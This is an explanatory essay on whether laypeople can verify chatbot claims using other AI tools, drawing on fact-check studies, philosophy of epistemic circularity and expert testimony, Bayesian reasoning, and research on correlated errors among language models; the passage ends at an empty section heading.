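# Can laypeople verify AI claims when the verification tools are themselves AI?

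## How people check AI answers with other AI tools

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on large language models, programs that build text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Their answers are fluent, but some of the content is false. People usually call plausible output with invented or inaccurate content a "hallucination". Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, distinguishes hallucinations from human misinformation because nobody meant to deceive and there is often no identifiable author to hold to account. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, and 81% recalled getting inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous month.

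People often check AI answers with more AI. On the social network X, anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and the network's AI assistant, Grok, usually answers within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million English-language requests of this kind to Grok and the AI search engine Perplexity between February and September 2025. Most of Grok's users on X (76.8%) had called on it only once, according to *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), an analysis of 169,137 posts. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) found that 10% of respondents worldwide use chatbots for news each week, and that a third of those users ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is. These figures don't show whether someone who could not judge the first answer can learn anything from a second AI tool's answer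 about it.

Here, a layperson is someone who lacks the expertise to judge a particular claim directly, so a heart surgeon is a layperson about tenancy law. An AI claim is any statement of fact in an AI system's output. A checker is any tool or model that someone uses to test another AI system's claim.

Verifying a claim means getting evidence that bears on the claim itself, while trusting its source means accepting the claim because of where it came from. Trust can be sensible if the source has a good record and something to lose. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, a study of people who took legal advice from chatbots, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out that clients do not have to assess a lawyer's advice, because lawyers are licensed, have professional duties and may be liable if they get it wrong. A chatbot's answer has no such safeguards, and the person who asked usually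 cannot assess it, since that takes the expertise they lacked when they asked. A layperson who checks the answer with a second AI tool may feel that she is verifying it, but she is only trusting another system unless the tool gives her evidence she can judge.

In an invented case, a reader sees a photograph of a flooded street that thousands of people have shared. She asks a chatbot about it, and the answer is that the photograph is genuine and that the flood killed 212 people.

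*Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster* (Nicholas, 2026), a fact-check for the Australian agency AAP, reports that fake and misattributed footage spread within a day of the flash floods that struck Nepal on 26 August 2026. Chatbots do get such pictures wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, spent five months putting neutrally worded questions about viral claims to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, and recorded 39 major errors. In one case, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all gave a false approval, accepting a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. Google objected that the test used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. These are fair objections to drawing an error rate from the trial, but they do not refute the 39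 recorded errors.

The reader has her doubts, then, and she has at least five tools within reach:

- A search summary takes in a typed query and returns a short AI-written answer with links to web pages.
- A second chatbot takes in whatever she gives it, perhaps the photograph and the first chatbot's answer together, and returns a written verdict, with or without sources.
- An image search takes in the photograph and returns web pages where the same picture, or one like it, appears.
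- An AI detector takes in a text or a file and returns a label or score for how likely it is that a machine made it, based on patterns in the item itself.
- A watermark reader takes in a file and returns whether it found a watermark, a hidden signal that a generator places in its output so that a matching reader can recognise it later.

These methods overlap more than the list suggests. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, the help page for the company's AI-written search summaries, notes that the summaries can appear when someone searches with an image. It also warns that they "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place.

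A blank result from a watermark reader is easy to misread. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a public reader in May 2026. The tool looks for SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, and for Content Credentials, signed information about a file's history that travels with the file. If it finds neither, it gives no verdict, because people can strip these signals out. At launch it covered only content from OpenAI's own tools, so a blank result for the flood photograph would not rule out that another company's generator made it.

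### Truth, support and origin

When people ask whether something is "real", they conflate three questions: whether the statement is true, whether the cited source supports it, and whether AI made the item. A claim is supported if its cited source backs it up, even if the claim is false. The question about AI is part of a broader question about origin, which covers who or what made an item and when.

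Knowing whether a picture or video is AI-made often doesn't settle whether the claim made with it is true. Full Fact's *Fake image of Nepal house goes viral* (2026) examined a picture of a lone house still standing in a valley devastated by the Nepal floods. It found that the picture was AI-made but that a very similar house really had survived. Nicholas found a real video on Facebook that was presented as footage from Nepal. It showed a 2021 landslide in Atami, Japan, and whoever posted it had reversed the clip. An AI detector that correctly labelled the clip as not AI-made would not have warned viewers that it was filmed somewhere else.

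A claim can also match its cited source and still be false. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's search summary cited an April Fool's joke and presented its story about microscopic bees that power computers as fact. An outdated death toll is a less obvious error. Nicholas's article of 27 August gave 160 confirmed deaths in the Nepal flood. *One month on, Nepal flood toll hits 1,453 as 5,285 remain missing* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the toll had reached 1,453 by 26 September, with 5,285 people still missing. A chatbot that cited Nicholas in late September and gave 160 as the current toll would have been supported by its source, but its figure would have been too low by a factor of nine.

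In the invented case, "genuine" means both that a camera took the photograph and that it shows this flood. The toll of 212 is a separate claim, which the picture cannot confirm. A reader who runs the file through a detector and gets a reassuring label has tested only whether a camera took the photograph.

People mostly want to know whether a statement is true. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, a 10% random sample of posts with phrases such as "is this true". Among the requests with an answer they could analyse, 89.8% concerned the truth of a statement, 5% the authenticity of an image or video, and 4.6% whether someone had really said a quotation. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. The others gave users no source to check; 59.8% of answers referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence.

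### The chain of checks

Suppose the reader pastes the first chatbot's answer into a second chatbot, and the second one agrees. She now has a new AI claim, namely that the first answer is correct. To rely on it she needs a warrant, some reason to think that this checker gets this kind of question right. If she looks for the warrant in a search summary, she has a third AI claim and needs a warrant for that one too. The chain looks like this:

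photograph and toll → first chatbot → second chatbot → search summary → ?

Each verdict in a chain of AI checks needs its own reason to be trusted, and agreement between two verdicts does not automatically provide one. Whether a chain made entirely of AI is circular reasoning is a separate dispute. People sometimes trust a verdict for very weak reasons. One of the eight chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed took a high confidence label to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer, so she "wouldn't need to do that".

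A chain of checks can also lead back to the original source without anyone noticing. The interviewees in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) mostly thought Microsoft's Copilot ran a web search and summarised the results. Many verified its answers with the same search engines they believed it had used. If a bad page near the top of the results caused the error, the same page will be there when they check. A check is independent if the cause of the original error does not make the check more likely to pass the false claim. By these people's own account of how Copilot works, their checks were not independent.

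The chain of checks can end outside AI, for example at a document the reader opens herself. Image search took Nicholas from the supposed Nepal video to an Australian news page dated 3 July 2021. Anybody can open such a page, watch the clip and read the date, so the search tool only had to find it.

An observation can also end it. A picture captioned "Cebu is drowning" spread in the Philippines after Typhoon Tino in November 2025. The fact-checkers at VERA Files reported that two AI detectors flagged it as AI-made, but the picture also had the Google Gemini logo in its lower right corner, which anyone could spot without expertise. For the flooded street, the equivalent might be a shop sign in the wrong language.

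Calculation is an underrated way to check an answer. IANS's *Nepal flood death toll reaches 469 as 977 remain out of contact* (28 August 2026) gives the number of bodies recovered in each of eight districts. These figures add up to 459, ten short of the total. Other districts may account for the difference, or one of the figures may be wrong. A reader can add the figures in a minute and see where the report needs a second look, without having to trust anyone else's sum.

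The chain can also end with a person or institution that has a track record. The figure of 469 came from Nepal's disaster authority, which was counting recovered bodies. For the picture of the house, Full Fact first used OpenAI's detector and then asked Siwei Lyu, a professor of digital forensics at the University at Buffalo, whose team reached the same conclusion. Readers who rely on these sources are trusting them rather than verifying the claim, but they can find out who the sources are, how they reached their findings and whether they have been right before. None of these endings is infallible. The authority's count matched its records on the Friday but was soon out of date.

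Researchers also use AI tools to check AI answers. Wack and Warren report that when Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it rated the post true 51.4% of the time. They used Claude to classify Grok's answers and had two people classify 100 of the same answers to test whether Claude had read them correctly. They then used Perplexity to reassess the posts behind 600 requests, so the final check on whether the posts were true also came from an AI tool. For that reason, Wack and Warren are careful to present the 51.4% as Grok's verdicts.

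### What people report doing

When researchers ask people how they check chatbot answers, people report using other sources more often than asking another chatbot. In the May 2025 survey by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% of respondents verified chatbot answers some of the time; 39 people never did and 14 always did. They mostly looked for more information online or read the sources the chatbot had given. Comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was were among the least common methods. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found a similar pattern. Of the student comments that described verification, 70% mentioned other sources, such as lecture slides or textbooks, and 30% mentioned going back to the same model, for instance to see whether it gave the same answer again.

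People also check selectively. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants explained how they had decided whether to trust a chatbot during a search task. Thirty-three always checked, 115 checked under certain conditions and 51 did not mention checking. The most common theme was agreement between sources, usually between the chatbot and a web search.

These survey responses probably understate how much people use AI to check AI answers. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that many people described AI answers in search as a first pass before they turned to non-AI sources. Because those answers now appear on the results page, someone who leaves a chatbot to "look it up online" and reads the summary at the top has consulted a second AI system. In a survey, she may well count that as a web search.

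The closest study of people who knowingly use one AI model to check another comes from law. Owens and colleagues searched six Reddit forums, three about law and three about AI products, for posts from January 2023 to January 2026. A keyword filter found 10,289 candidates. Gemini flagged those describing the use of AI on a real legal matter, and two authors reviewed the flagged posts by hand. That left 153 separate accounts of such use, with 5,341 comments and replies. The authors acknowledge that their own use of Gemini, with humans validating its output, is a small-scale version of the practice they study.

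In fifteen of the accounts (9.8%), the person had put the problem to several models and compared the answers. One user described making the models "argue with each other" to expose errors and omissions, but the study did not test whether this worked. In 17.3% of the accounts, people reported what Owens and colleagues call independent verification, which covers comparison with another model as well as consulting an authoritative legal source or a professional. Comparison between models seems to account for more than half of these cases. This sense of "independent" is looser than the one above, because two models can make the same mistake.

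In roughly 30 posts (19.6%), the person shared a chatbot's answer on Reddit for comment while the comments could still change what they did next. Most accounts mentioned neither kind of check. Some of those people may have called a lawyer without writing about it, so the study gives only an upper limit on unchecked advice. Invented or incorrect law or citations came up in 13.1% of the accounts, and one user nearly failed to serve papers on a defendant after relying on a hallucinated court address.

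A check can end outside AI, with human readers, but who responds depends heavily on the forum. Posts in the forums about AI products drew 38.4 reactions on average, compared with 2.5 in the legal forums. Substantive legal discussion made up 65.9% of the human reactions in the legal forums and 11.3% in the others. Of the 4,993 human reactions in the collection, 77 came mainly from a professional's point of view.

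## Whether checking AI with AI is circular reasoning

The reader with the flood photograph now has one chatbot's claim that 212 people died and a second chatbot that agrees. A sceptic could argue that she is no better off than before she checked:

1. The reader cannot judge the figure of 212 herself.
2. So she has good reason to believe it only if she has good reason to trust whatever supplied it.
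3. She has no such reason in the case of the first chatbot, which is why she wanted a check.
4. The second chatbot's approval helps only if she has good reason to think that it gets questions like this right.
5. She cannot judge that either, so she has to ask another AI tool, and step 4 applies to that tool too.
6. Sooner or later she runs out of tools. She must then stop at one she has no reason to trust, or go back to one she has already used.

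If every step holds, even a hundred checks would give her no more reason to believe the figure than she started with. The weak point is the assumption in step 5 that only another AI tool can show her whether a checker is any good.

Ancient sceptics made a similar argument about all knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* calls it the problem of the criterion. To know that a source's reports are true, we first have to know that the source is reliable, but to know that it is reliable, we first have to know that some of its reports are true. Checking it against a second source raises the same problem for the second source, and because we have a finite number of sources, we eventually have to reuse one. This applies to eyesight and memory as much as to chatbots. Anyone who accepts that a person can learn the date of a news page by reading it needs a reason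 other than circularity to reject AI checkers.

### Copies of the morning paper

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone who isn't sure he has remembered a train's departure time correctly, and who checks by picturing the timetable page. Wittgenstein objects that the picture can confirm the first memory only if it is itself correct, and nothing has tested it. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. He is discussing whether a dictionary that exists only in the imagination could justify a translation, and he answers that "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

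The second copy of the paper is useless because it would match the first whether the story was true or false. Asking the same chatbot twice is slightly better, because chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness and the answers can differ. A different death toll the second time would be a good reason to doubt both. Two matching answers are weaker evidence, since a model that learned a wrong figure in training can keep repeating it. A chatbot from another company is more like a different newspaper, which might have its own reporter in Nepal or might have printed the same agency story. The reader often can't tell which.

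Wittgenstein also describes a person who guesses the time by moving the hands of a clock until their position strikes him as right. Someone who rewords a question until the chatbot gives the answer she expected is doing much the same thing, because she ends up with her own guess in the chatbot's words.

### Systems that vouch for themselves

The philosopher William Alston used the term "epistemic circularity" for arguments that defend a source's reliability with premises drawn from that same source. His main example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is sense perception. Suppose somebody collects many cases in which people saw something correctly and concludes that perception is reliable. Somebody had to use perception to confirm that those people were right. The argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because the conclusion is not one of the premises, but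 nobody can defend the premises for long without assuming the conclusion.

Alston thought that we cannot avoid this circularity with basic sources such as perception and memory. He also held that a circular argument can justify its conclusion if the source is in fact reliable. But then, if crystal balls were reliable, a record compiled by crystal ball could justify believing that they are. Such an argument doesn't help someone trying to tell good sources from bad ones. Alston was uneasy about his own view, and Lynch and Silva argue in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* that he was right to be.

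Jonathan Vogel's example of a fuel gauge, as David James Barnett retells it in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), illustrates the fault. Roxanne's car has a reliable gauge, but she has no reason to think it is reliable and no other way to find out how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads full. She concludes that the tank is full, and so that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads a quarter, and she reasons the same way. After ten days she credits the gauge with a perfect record. Vogel calls this bootstrapping, and most philosophers agree that something is wrong with it. Stewart Cohen objects more generally that any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable makes knowledge of its reliability too easy to get.

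A chatbot user makes Roxanne's mistake if she asks twenty history questions, has the chatbot mark its own answers, and trusts the resulting score of twenty out of twenty. The perfect score is poor evidence that the answers are right, because whatever led the model to give a wrong date can also lead it to mark that date as correct. A low score would have been more informative, since models do sometimes correct themselves.

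A quicker way to go wrong is to trust a source because it says it is reliable. Barnett imagines an island inhabited by knights, who answer every yes-or-no question correctly; knaves, who answer every one incorrectly; and fools, who answer at random. A visitor named Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, hears "yes" and believes him. A knave would also have said yes, and so would a fool half the time. The interviewee who relied on a chatbot's high confidence label was in Raymond's position.

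The sceptic is right that in these cases a system's own word can't settle a doubt about whether the system is reliable. Barnett, however, argues that the problem isn't limited to questions about a source's own reliability. On his view, Raymond would have been equally wrong to ask the stranger for directions, because he had no prior reason to think the stranger was reliable about anything. If so, the reader who asks an untested second chatbot about the death toll makes the same mistake as someone who asks it whether it is reliable. Barnett's argument broadens the sceptic's case, but it also suggests that readers can avoid the mistake by getting some reason to trust the checker before using it.

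Some philosophers think this demands too much, and that people may accept what a source tells them unless they have reason not to. That wouldn't help the reader, who already has doubts. Once somebody has reason to think a source is unreliable, more claims from the same source cannot remove the doubt.

### What a layperson can find out about an expert

People had this problem with human experts long before chatbots. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might have: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, third-party assessments of the two experts' competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

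A layperson has trouble using experts' arguments to decide whom to trust, because only an expert can judge many of the premises. Goldman suggests that she can sometimes judge how well the experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He is much warier of quick and smooth delivery, which a well-coached witness can also produce. A chatbot's smoothness is almost no evidence that it is right, since its false answers are as fluent as its true ones.

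Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Someone who reads that an AI checker is 98% accurate can at least find out whether the company selling it ran the test.

When people explained how they decided whether to trust a chatbot, the evidence they mentioned most often was agreement. Goldman thinks agreement can be worthless as evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence for the guru's opinion, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as he is. The same is true of a rumour when everyone who repeats it has simply accepted it.

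A follower's agreement can add nothing even if he doesn't always copy the guru. Suppose he agrees with the guru only 40% of the time. If he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right, his agreement still adds nothing. It adds something only if he is more likely to agree when the guru is right. That could happen if he reached the opinion on his own, as a second eyewitness does, or if he checked the guru's reasons for mistakes. This condition is weaker than full independence, so a second chatbot that shares some of the first one's errors but catches others still provides some evidence. It provides less than an independent check would, and how much less depends on how often both chatbots are wrong together.

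Sources can also be dependent without copying each other. In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Zach Barnett imagines millions of people who can tell a chick's sex from the way it struts. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. If they all call a chick male, an onlooker should be 90% confident that it is, just as if only one of them had said so. This holds even if they have never met, because anyone who knew the set-up could have predicted that they would all agree. Two chatbots from rival companies could be dependent in the same way if they were trained on much the same web pages.

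### Whether followers can count

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Alves and Posselt describe his example in their Portuguese-language survey of the dispute, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. A meteorologist forecasts a cold day, and several sensible people who know her record believe her. They may be good judges of meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology, so their belief is a reason to trust the forecast. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate science. He ​argues that even if most climate scientists took their view from a few colleagues, they would be good at telling which colleagues to believe.

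Jennifer Lackey defends dependent agreement on similar grounds. In the exam case Zach Barnett uses to explain her view, Chad copies Beth's answer to a logic problem. If he checked her working first, or made sure she was good at logic, his agreement seems to be some evidence that the answer is right.

Barnett replies that agreement adds evidence only if disagreement was possible. If Chad goes over Beth's working but never changes an answer, his check adds no evidence, whereas it adds some if he catches half of her mistakes. If all he did was judge that Beth was good at logic, that judgment is the evidence, and it would be just as useful if he had missed the exam.

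Barnett's argument is more convincing, and his test can also accommodate Coady's example. Good judges of forecasters would have ignored a bad forecaster, so their support was not guaranteed. They are also more likely to follow someone who turns out to be right, which is what Goldman required.

The same test applies to AI. Suppose two chatbots both give the Nepali disaster authority's death toll. If each found several figures and chose the authority's over one from an anonymous Facebook post, the second chatbot's choice is further evidence that the authority is a good source. If both simply took the first search result, the search engine's ranking determined both answers, and the second answer adds no evidence.

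### Calibrating a checker

Roxanne could check her fuel gauge at a petrol station. If the gauge reads a quarter on a 40-litre tank and filling the tank takes about 30 litres, the gauge was right. If she does this at several levels, she has calibrated the gauge without learning how it works. Similarly, someone can test a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water without knowing why the liquid rises.

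Goldman gives a comparable answer for experts. He thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, and that she can check them because some matters that only experts can judge at first become easy for anyone to judge later. In 2000 an ordinary person could not know whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can tell that the car now runs. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right must know something, even if the novice has no idea what it is.

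Testers can do the same with AI checkers. They collect claims, establish by other means whether they are true, run them through the checker and count its mistakes. Suppose they use 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and the checker passes 95 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones. A pass is then 9.5 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so it is evidence that a claim is true, even if no one can explain how the model reached its verdict. Because the test used only 100 false claims, the long-run rate of false approvals could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

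The sceptic's argument fails at step 5, where the sceptic assumed that only another AI tool could show whether a checker was reliable. The testers showed this without one, by comparing the checker's verdicts with answers they already had from their eyesight, their memory and other people's records. Those sources raise Alston's problem, but so does everything else that anyone knows. Wack and Warren's human check on Claude's classifications was a small test of this kind.

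The answer key must not come from the system being tested, or from one that shares its mistakes. If a second model wrote the key and the two models share errors, a perfect score may be no better evidence than Roxanne's ten days of readings. The test also needs false claims, because a checker that approves everything gets a perfect score on a set of true ones.

A layperson can run a small test of an AI checker herself, but it is easy to read too much into the result. Goldman points out that an expert often has to choose among countless possible answers, so a correct one is unlikely to be a lucky guess. A checker that only answers "true" or "false" can more easily be right by luck. Someone tossing a coin would get eight or more answers right out of ten about one time in eighteen. Even a thorough test may not apply to other subjects, so a heart surgeon who has tested a chatbot on heart surgery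 can still know very little about how it does on tenancy law.

### Taking the calibration on trust

Most people will never test a checker properly themselves. They will read that somebody else did, and believe it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) explains that this kind of reliance is common because each of us holds too many beliefs to gather the evidence for all of them in a lifetime. He concludes that a layperson's reliance on experts is blind. Goldman thinks this goes too far, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, without knowing what those reasons are.

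A reader who relies on a published error rate has therefore just moved her trust from a chatbot to the people who tested it. That helps only if she can find out something about them. She can look up who paid for the test, where the correct answers came from and whether anyone outside the company got similar results. These questions are much easier to answer than whether 212 people died in a flood.

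Even an honest test may not apply to the reader's case, because the model may have changed since. Google objected that the models in Full Fact's trial were out of date, and that objection would also apply to a good result. Goldman allows a novice to infer that people trained by proven experts are probably competent too. A company's next model perhaps deserves some credit on the same grounds, but it could be worse at the task the reader needs it for.

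People may also use a checker on topics its test didn't cover. A mercury thermometer that reads correctly in ice and in boiling water is useless below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. AI checkers can't avoid this problem, because testers need claims whose answers they already know, while people often want to check claims that nobody has settled, such as the death toll on the second day of a flood. Testers can score the checker's answer once the count is final, but by then the model may have been replaced.

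Adversaries are a harder problem because a forger can try a fake picture on a public checker before posting it. Suppose tests correctly show that the checker approves 10% of fakes. A forger who makes 20 versions has about an 88% chance that at least one will pass, if the checker's mistakes on them are independent, and he will post that one. The 10% figure doesn't apply to a picture that somebody selected because it passed.

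### Fixed rules before models

Some checks do not require a model's judgment. Ordinary software can use fixed rules to check whether a cited article exists, whether its date matches the one the chatbot gave, whether a quoted sentence appears in the document, and whether a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles, leads to the right paper. The software gives the same result every time, and when it makes a mistake, someone can find the rule responsible. Proof checkers, which test each step of a formal mathematical proof, are the most rigorous tools of this kind.

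So it makes sense to run the fixed checks first and use a model only for what they leave open, such as whether a passage supports the claim. The model then has a narrower question and a real document to work from, and a person can make the final decision if a lot depends on it. The Reddit user with the hallucinated court address needed only the court's own list of addresses. It is important to do the lookup outside the chatbot, because a chatbot asked whether a DOI works may answer without trying the link.

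People who favour this approach admit that fixed rules miss a great deal. Rules can give clear grounds for rejecting a citation, but a citation that passes isn't necessarily reliable. An invented source can pass, and fabricated health claims often look ordinary. A real source can also be wrong or irrelevant to the claim. The old Nepal death toll of 160 would pass all these checks unless somebody had also written a rule about how quickly such figures go out of date.

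## How much a second AI's agreement is worth

The second chatbot's approval counts as evidence for the toll of 212 only if the chatbot is more likely to approve a true answer than a false one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, tells the reader how strong that evidence is. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after approval = odds before approval × P(approval if true) ÷ P(approval if false)

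Suppose the first chatbot is right 90% of the time on questions like this, so the odds that its answer is true start at 9 to 1. Suppose also that a checker always passes a true answer and passes a false one 10% of the time. An approval is then ten times as likely for a true answer as for a false one, so it raises the odds to 90 to 1, a probability of 98.9%.

For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are true and 100 are false. The checker passes all the true answers and 10 of the false ones, so 900 of the 910 answers it passes are true. A second, independent checker passes the 900 true answers and one of the 10 false ones, so 900 of the 901 answers approved by both are true, or 99.9%.

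The result depends a lot on how likely the answer was to be true before the check. People tend to check answers they already doubt, and a chatbot that is right 90% of the time overall may do much worse on those. If only half the answers a person checks are true, one approval from a second AI raises the chance that an answer is true from 50% to 90.9%.

### Errors that every checker shares

The second approval was so valuable because the second checker caught nine of the ten false answers that the first had missed. Now suppose that 30 of the 100 false answers are ones that every checker passes, perhaps because the same wrong figure is all over the web. On the other 70, the checkers still err independently, 10% of the time. If c is the share of errors that all checkers have in common and f is the false-approval rate on the rest, then

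P(all n checkers approve a false answer) = c + (1 − c)fⁿ

With c = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the first checker passes 37 of the 100 false answers, including the 30 that every checker passes. If a second checker is added, both pass 30.7 on average, and even a hundred checkers would all pass the same 30.

| Approvals | Confidence, no shared errors | Confidence, 30% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.0% |
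| One | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Two | 99.9% | 96.7% |
| Three | 99.99% | 96.8% |
| Any number | approaches 100% | never above 96.8% |

However many checkers approve an answer, the odds that it is true can never rise above the starting odds divided by c. Here that ceiling is 9 ÷ 0.3, or 30 to 1. If only half the answers were true to begin with, the ceiling would be a 76.9% probability. Even if checkers shared just 1% of errors, a thousand approvals would be worth no more than two independent ones were in the first example.

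The 30% is an invented figure, and measuring the real one would require running both checkers on the same false claims and counting how often they fail together. In this example, the second checker passes 83% of the false answers that got past the first, so two approvals give a user 96.7% confidence. If she had tested only one checker, she would know that it passes 37% of false answers. She might then assume that the two checkers' errors are independent, multiply 37% by 37% to conclude that both would pass a false answer only 14% of the time, and overestimate her confidence at 98.5%.

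### Condorcet's jury

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that if voters choose between two options, and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added and approaches certainty. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time, and fifteen produce one 95% of the time. The theorem requires the voters to be right or wrong independently of one another.

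The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't guarantee independent votes, because jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses. If a witness lies convincingly, many of them will be wrong together. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence is normal in courtrooms and on many expert panels. Two chatbots that summarise the same search results are in the same position as those jurors.

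Later versions of the theorem allow for misleading evidence. If the evidence misleads most voters on some questions, larger groups still do better than small ones, but their reliability levels off below 100%. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the group "cannot beat the facts". *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a similar limit for AI committees. When errors tend to fall on the same cases, even a very large committee still has some chance of being wrong.

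### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest count of shared errors. It compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

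The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a false-approval rate, which would cover every question the first model got wrong, including those the second got right. Suppose the first model gives 100 wrong answers, and the second also gets 40 of those questions wrong. If 60% of those 40 answers match the first model's, the second repeats the first's mistake 24 times. A user who treats a matching answer as approval would then have a false-approval rate of 24%.

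Judging an answer is also a different task from answering a question. A model might approve a wrong answer that it wouldn't have given itself, or notice a mistake that it would have made. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) came closer to the reader's situation by having nine models judge, without an answer key, whether free-text answers from 39 models were right. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%. So the judge approved too many answers from both models and ranked the weaker one higher.

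To find out whether judges favour models that resemble them, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that two good models wouldn't score highly on merely because both were usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

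If those two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. Checking a chatbot's answer with another company's model therefore doesn't guarantee an impartial check, because the two models can still be similar.

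Both 2025 papers found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. The models they tested are now old. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues had 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, answer 305 multiple-choice questions from memory. Claude Opus answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet, which Anthropic also makes. This fits the 2025 trend but is weaker evidence for it, because the comparison counted all matching answers, and strong models will often match because both are right.

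In their test of majority voting, the 15 models' majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while Gemini alone was right 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a person looking only at the answers can't tell which model that is. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, so a user who picked one at random would have done worse than the vote. If the models had been independent, each with that accuracy, the majority would have been correct about 98% of the time. The vote fell well short of this because the models often failed together.

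Complete agreement was more reliable. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so when every model chose the same option, that option was right at least 95% of the time. That is higher than the best single model's accuracy, but the models all agreed on only about a third of the questions, presumably the easier ones.

Statisticians also express shared error as an effective number of opinions. If the errors of n checkers correlate with one another at r, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they err in lockstep, their answers are worth about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.5, five checkers are worth 1.7 and a hundred are worth just under 2. Several measurements from 2026 fall in this region:

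- *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software packages and found their votes worth about 1.6 independent ones.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.
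- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine models was worth about two.

These numbers measure how much pooling stabilizes a result, not the probability that a unanimous answer is true, which also depends on how good the models are.

Errors are even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Some of this overlap was unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes all sensible forecasts miss in the same direction. The gap between models and people is therefore more informative than the 0.77, though the human figures come from other research.

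### Why models share errors

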